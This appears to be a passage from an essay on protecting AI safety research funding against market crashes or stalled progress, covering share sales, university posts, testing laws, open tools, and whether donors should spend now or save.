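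The Gates Foundation held only 2 per cent of its $23.8 billion in assets in shares. The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003) reports that the foundation earned nearly 9 per cent a year over five years, mostly from bonds, and did better than 95 per cent of other foundations.

This comparison is a little unfair because it comes from just after a crash. Packard's finance chief, George Vera, noted that the foundation had owned about $118 million in 1985 and more than $1 billion by 1993. "We had a great run," he told the Chronicle. A foundation that had sold early would have missed much of that growth. If the owner of $100 million in pledged shares sells half, charities get $75 million instead of $50 million if the price then halves, but $150 million instead of $200 million if it doubles.

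Safety donors have an extra reason to sell AI shares, because a crash would hurt many of the field's other donors too. They also have an extra reason to keep them, because if AI advances faster than expected, the shares might soar just when safety research needs more money. But share prices can fall while AI keeps improving, and a group that loses its staff in a crash can't wait for prices to recover. It seems reasonable to sell at least enough to cover promised grants, though Anthropic's employees mostly can't sell even that much before spring 2027.

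### University posts and bodies set up by law

Faculty members in the NIH study kept their jobs because their universities did not depend on a single grant to employ them. A permanent university post could protect a safety researcher in the same way. It would do much less for junior researchers in the same laboratory, who were the most likely to leave in the study. Tenure protects the person who has it, but Brown and colleagues' results show that universities can still save money after a loss by hiring fewer new faculty.

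Universities also create permanent posts slowly, and a salary alone doesn't pay for computing power or access to the newest models. A safety professor without grants might have to switch to cheaper theoretical questions during a slump, but would still be in the field and could train new researchers later.

For government bodies, the evidence comes mainly from individual cases. A law can give a testing centre a purpose that a minister can't easily change, whereas the American commerce secretary renamed and redirected CAISI himself. But a law doesn't guarantee money or good treatment. The NIH has a firm legal basis and still lost control of much of its grant-making in 2025. The best protection would probably be a law that sets out the centre's duties and provides several years of funding, but legislatures rarely agree to this.

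### Legal requirements for testing

A law requiring companies to test their systems would give evaluators paying customers, but the closest precedents show that such demand can disappear. The British defence ministry withdrew Standard 00-55 for nine years, and research on checking expert systems faded when industry stopped building them.

A testing law would protect evaluators better against a fall in share prices than against a stall in AI progress. Companies would still release models that needed tests if share prices fell, but they might release few new ones if progress stalled.

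The main drawback of a law requiring AI testing is that companies would have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest evaluator the regulator will accept. Such a law also leaves out basic research. A tax or fee on developers could fund that research, but politicians would have to defend it whenever companies complained about the cost.

### Open tools and records

Publishing software, data and failed experiments is the cheapest of these protections. When a team breaks up, others can continue its work using shared data like NIST's speech recordings or free software like Inspect.

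The tools will still stop running unless somebody maintains them, as some of the programs in the Fifth Generation archive have. Some safety work also can't be fully open, because some tests have to stay hidden and criminals could use a published attack.

Records can't replace people. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that a research project produces both public findings and a researcher who understands them better than anyone else and has the best ideas about what to try next. If that person leaves the field, much of the findings' value may be lost. A funder with little money left might therefore do more good by keeping a few experienced people than by paying for an archive.

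### Spending now or saving

All of these protections use money or time that could have gone into research immediately. If powerful AI is only a few years off, a large reserve might still be unspent when it arrives, and by then it would be too late for the money to make AI safer.

Whether a donor should save or spend now depends on how soon powerful AI is likely to arrive. Suppose the donor can earn 5 per cent a year on savings, a dollar buys the same amount of research every year, and money is useless for safety once powerful AI exists. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it arrives in the coming year, $100 saved is worth 0.9 × $105 = $94.50 on average, so it is better to spend it now. If the chance is 2 per cent, the same $100 is worth $102.90, and saving is better. The break-even point is about 4.8 per cent a year, which, if it stays constant, means a 22 per cent chance within five years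 and 39 per cent within ten. Donors who think powerful AI is more likely than that should lean towards spending.

A field can't use unlimited money well in one year, so more detailed models recommend spending a fraction of the total each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that donors as a group should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that donors were then spending at most 3 per cent, though spending has risen steeply since. In most cases their best schedule was only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending just the interest, so under their model, moderate errors in timing may not be disastrous.

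*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5 per cent a year, even if powerful AI is expected soon, though its author says the model is incorrect. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* summarises an older tradition of "patient philanthropy", which holds that donors who care about the distant future almost as much as the present should invest now and give more later. This approach makes most sense for people who expect powerful AI to take decades, or who think research will be far more useful once researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

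The case for spending now is much stronger against endowments than against short reserves. Someone who expects powerful AI in four years has little use for a $200 million fund that pays out $10 million a year, because most of the money would still be unspent when the AI arrived. But the market could crash in the first year, and a group with no reserve might close before the fourth, when its work would matter most. Even people with very short timelines therefore have reason to keep a year or two of runway, stagger their grants and sell some shares. People who expect a longer wait have more reason to fund endowments and university posts, and to let the field grow more slowly.
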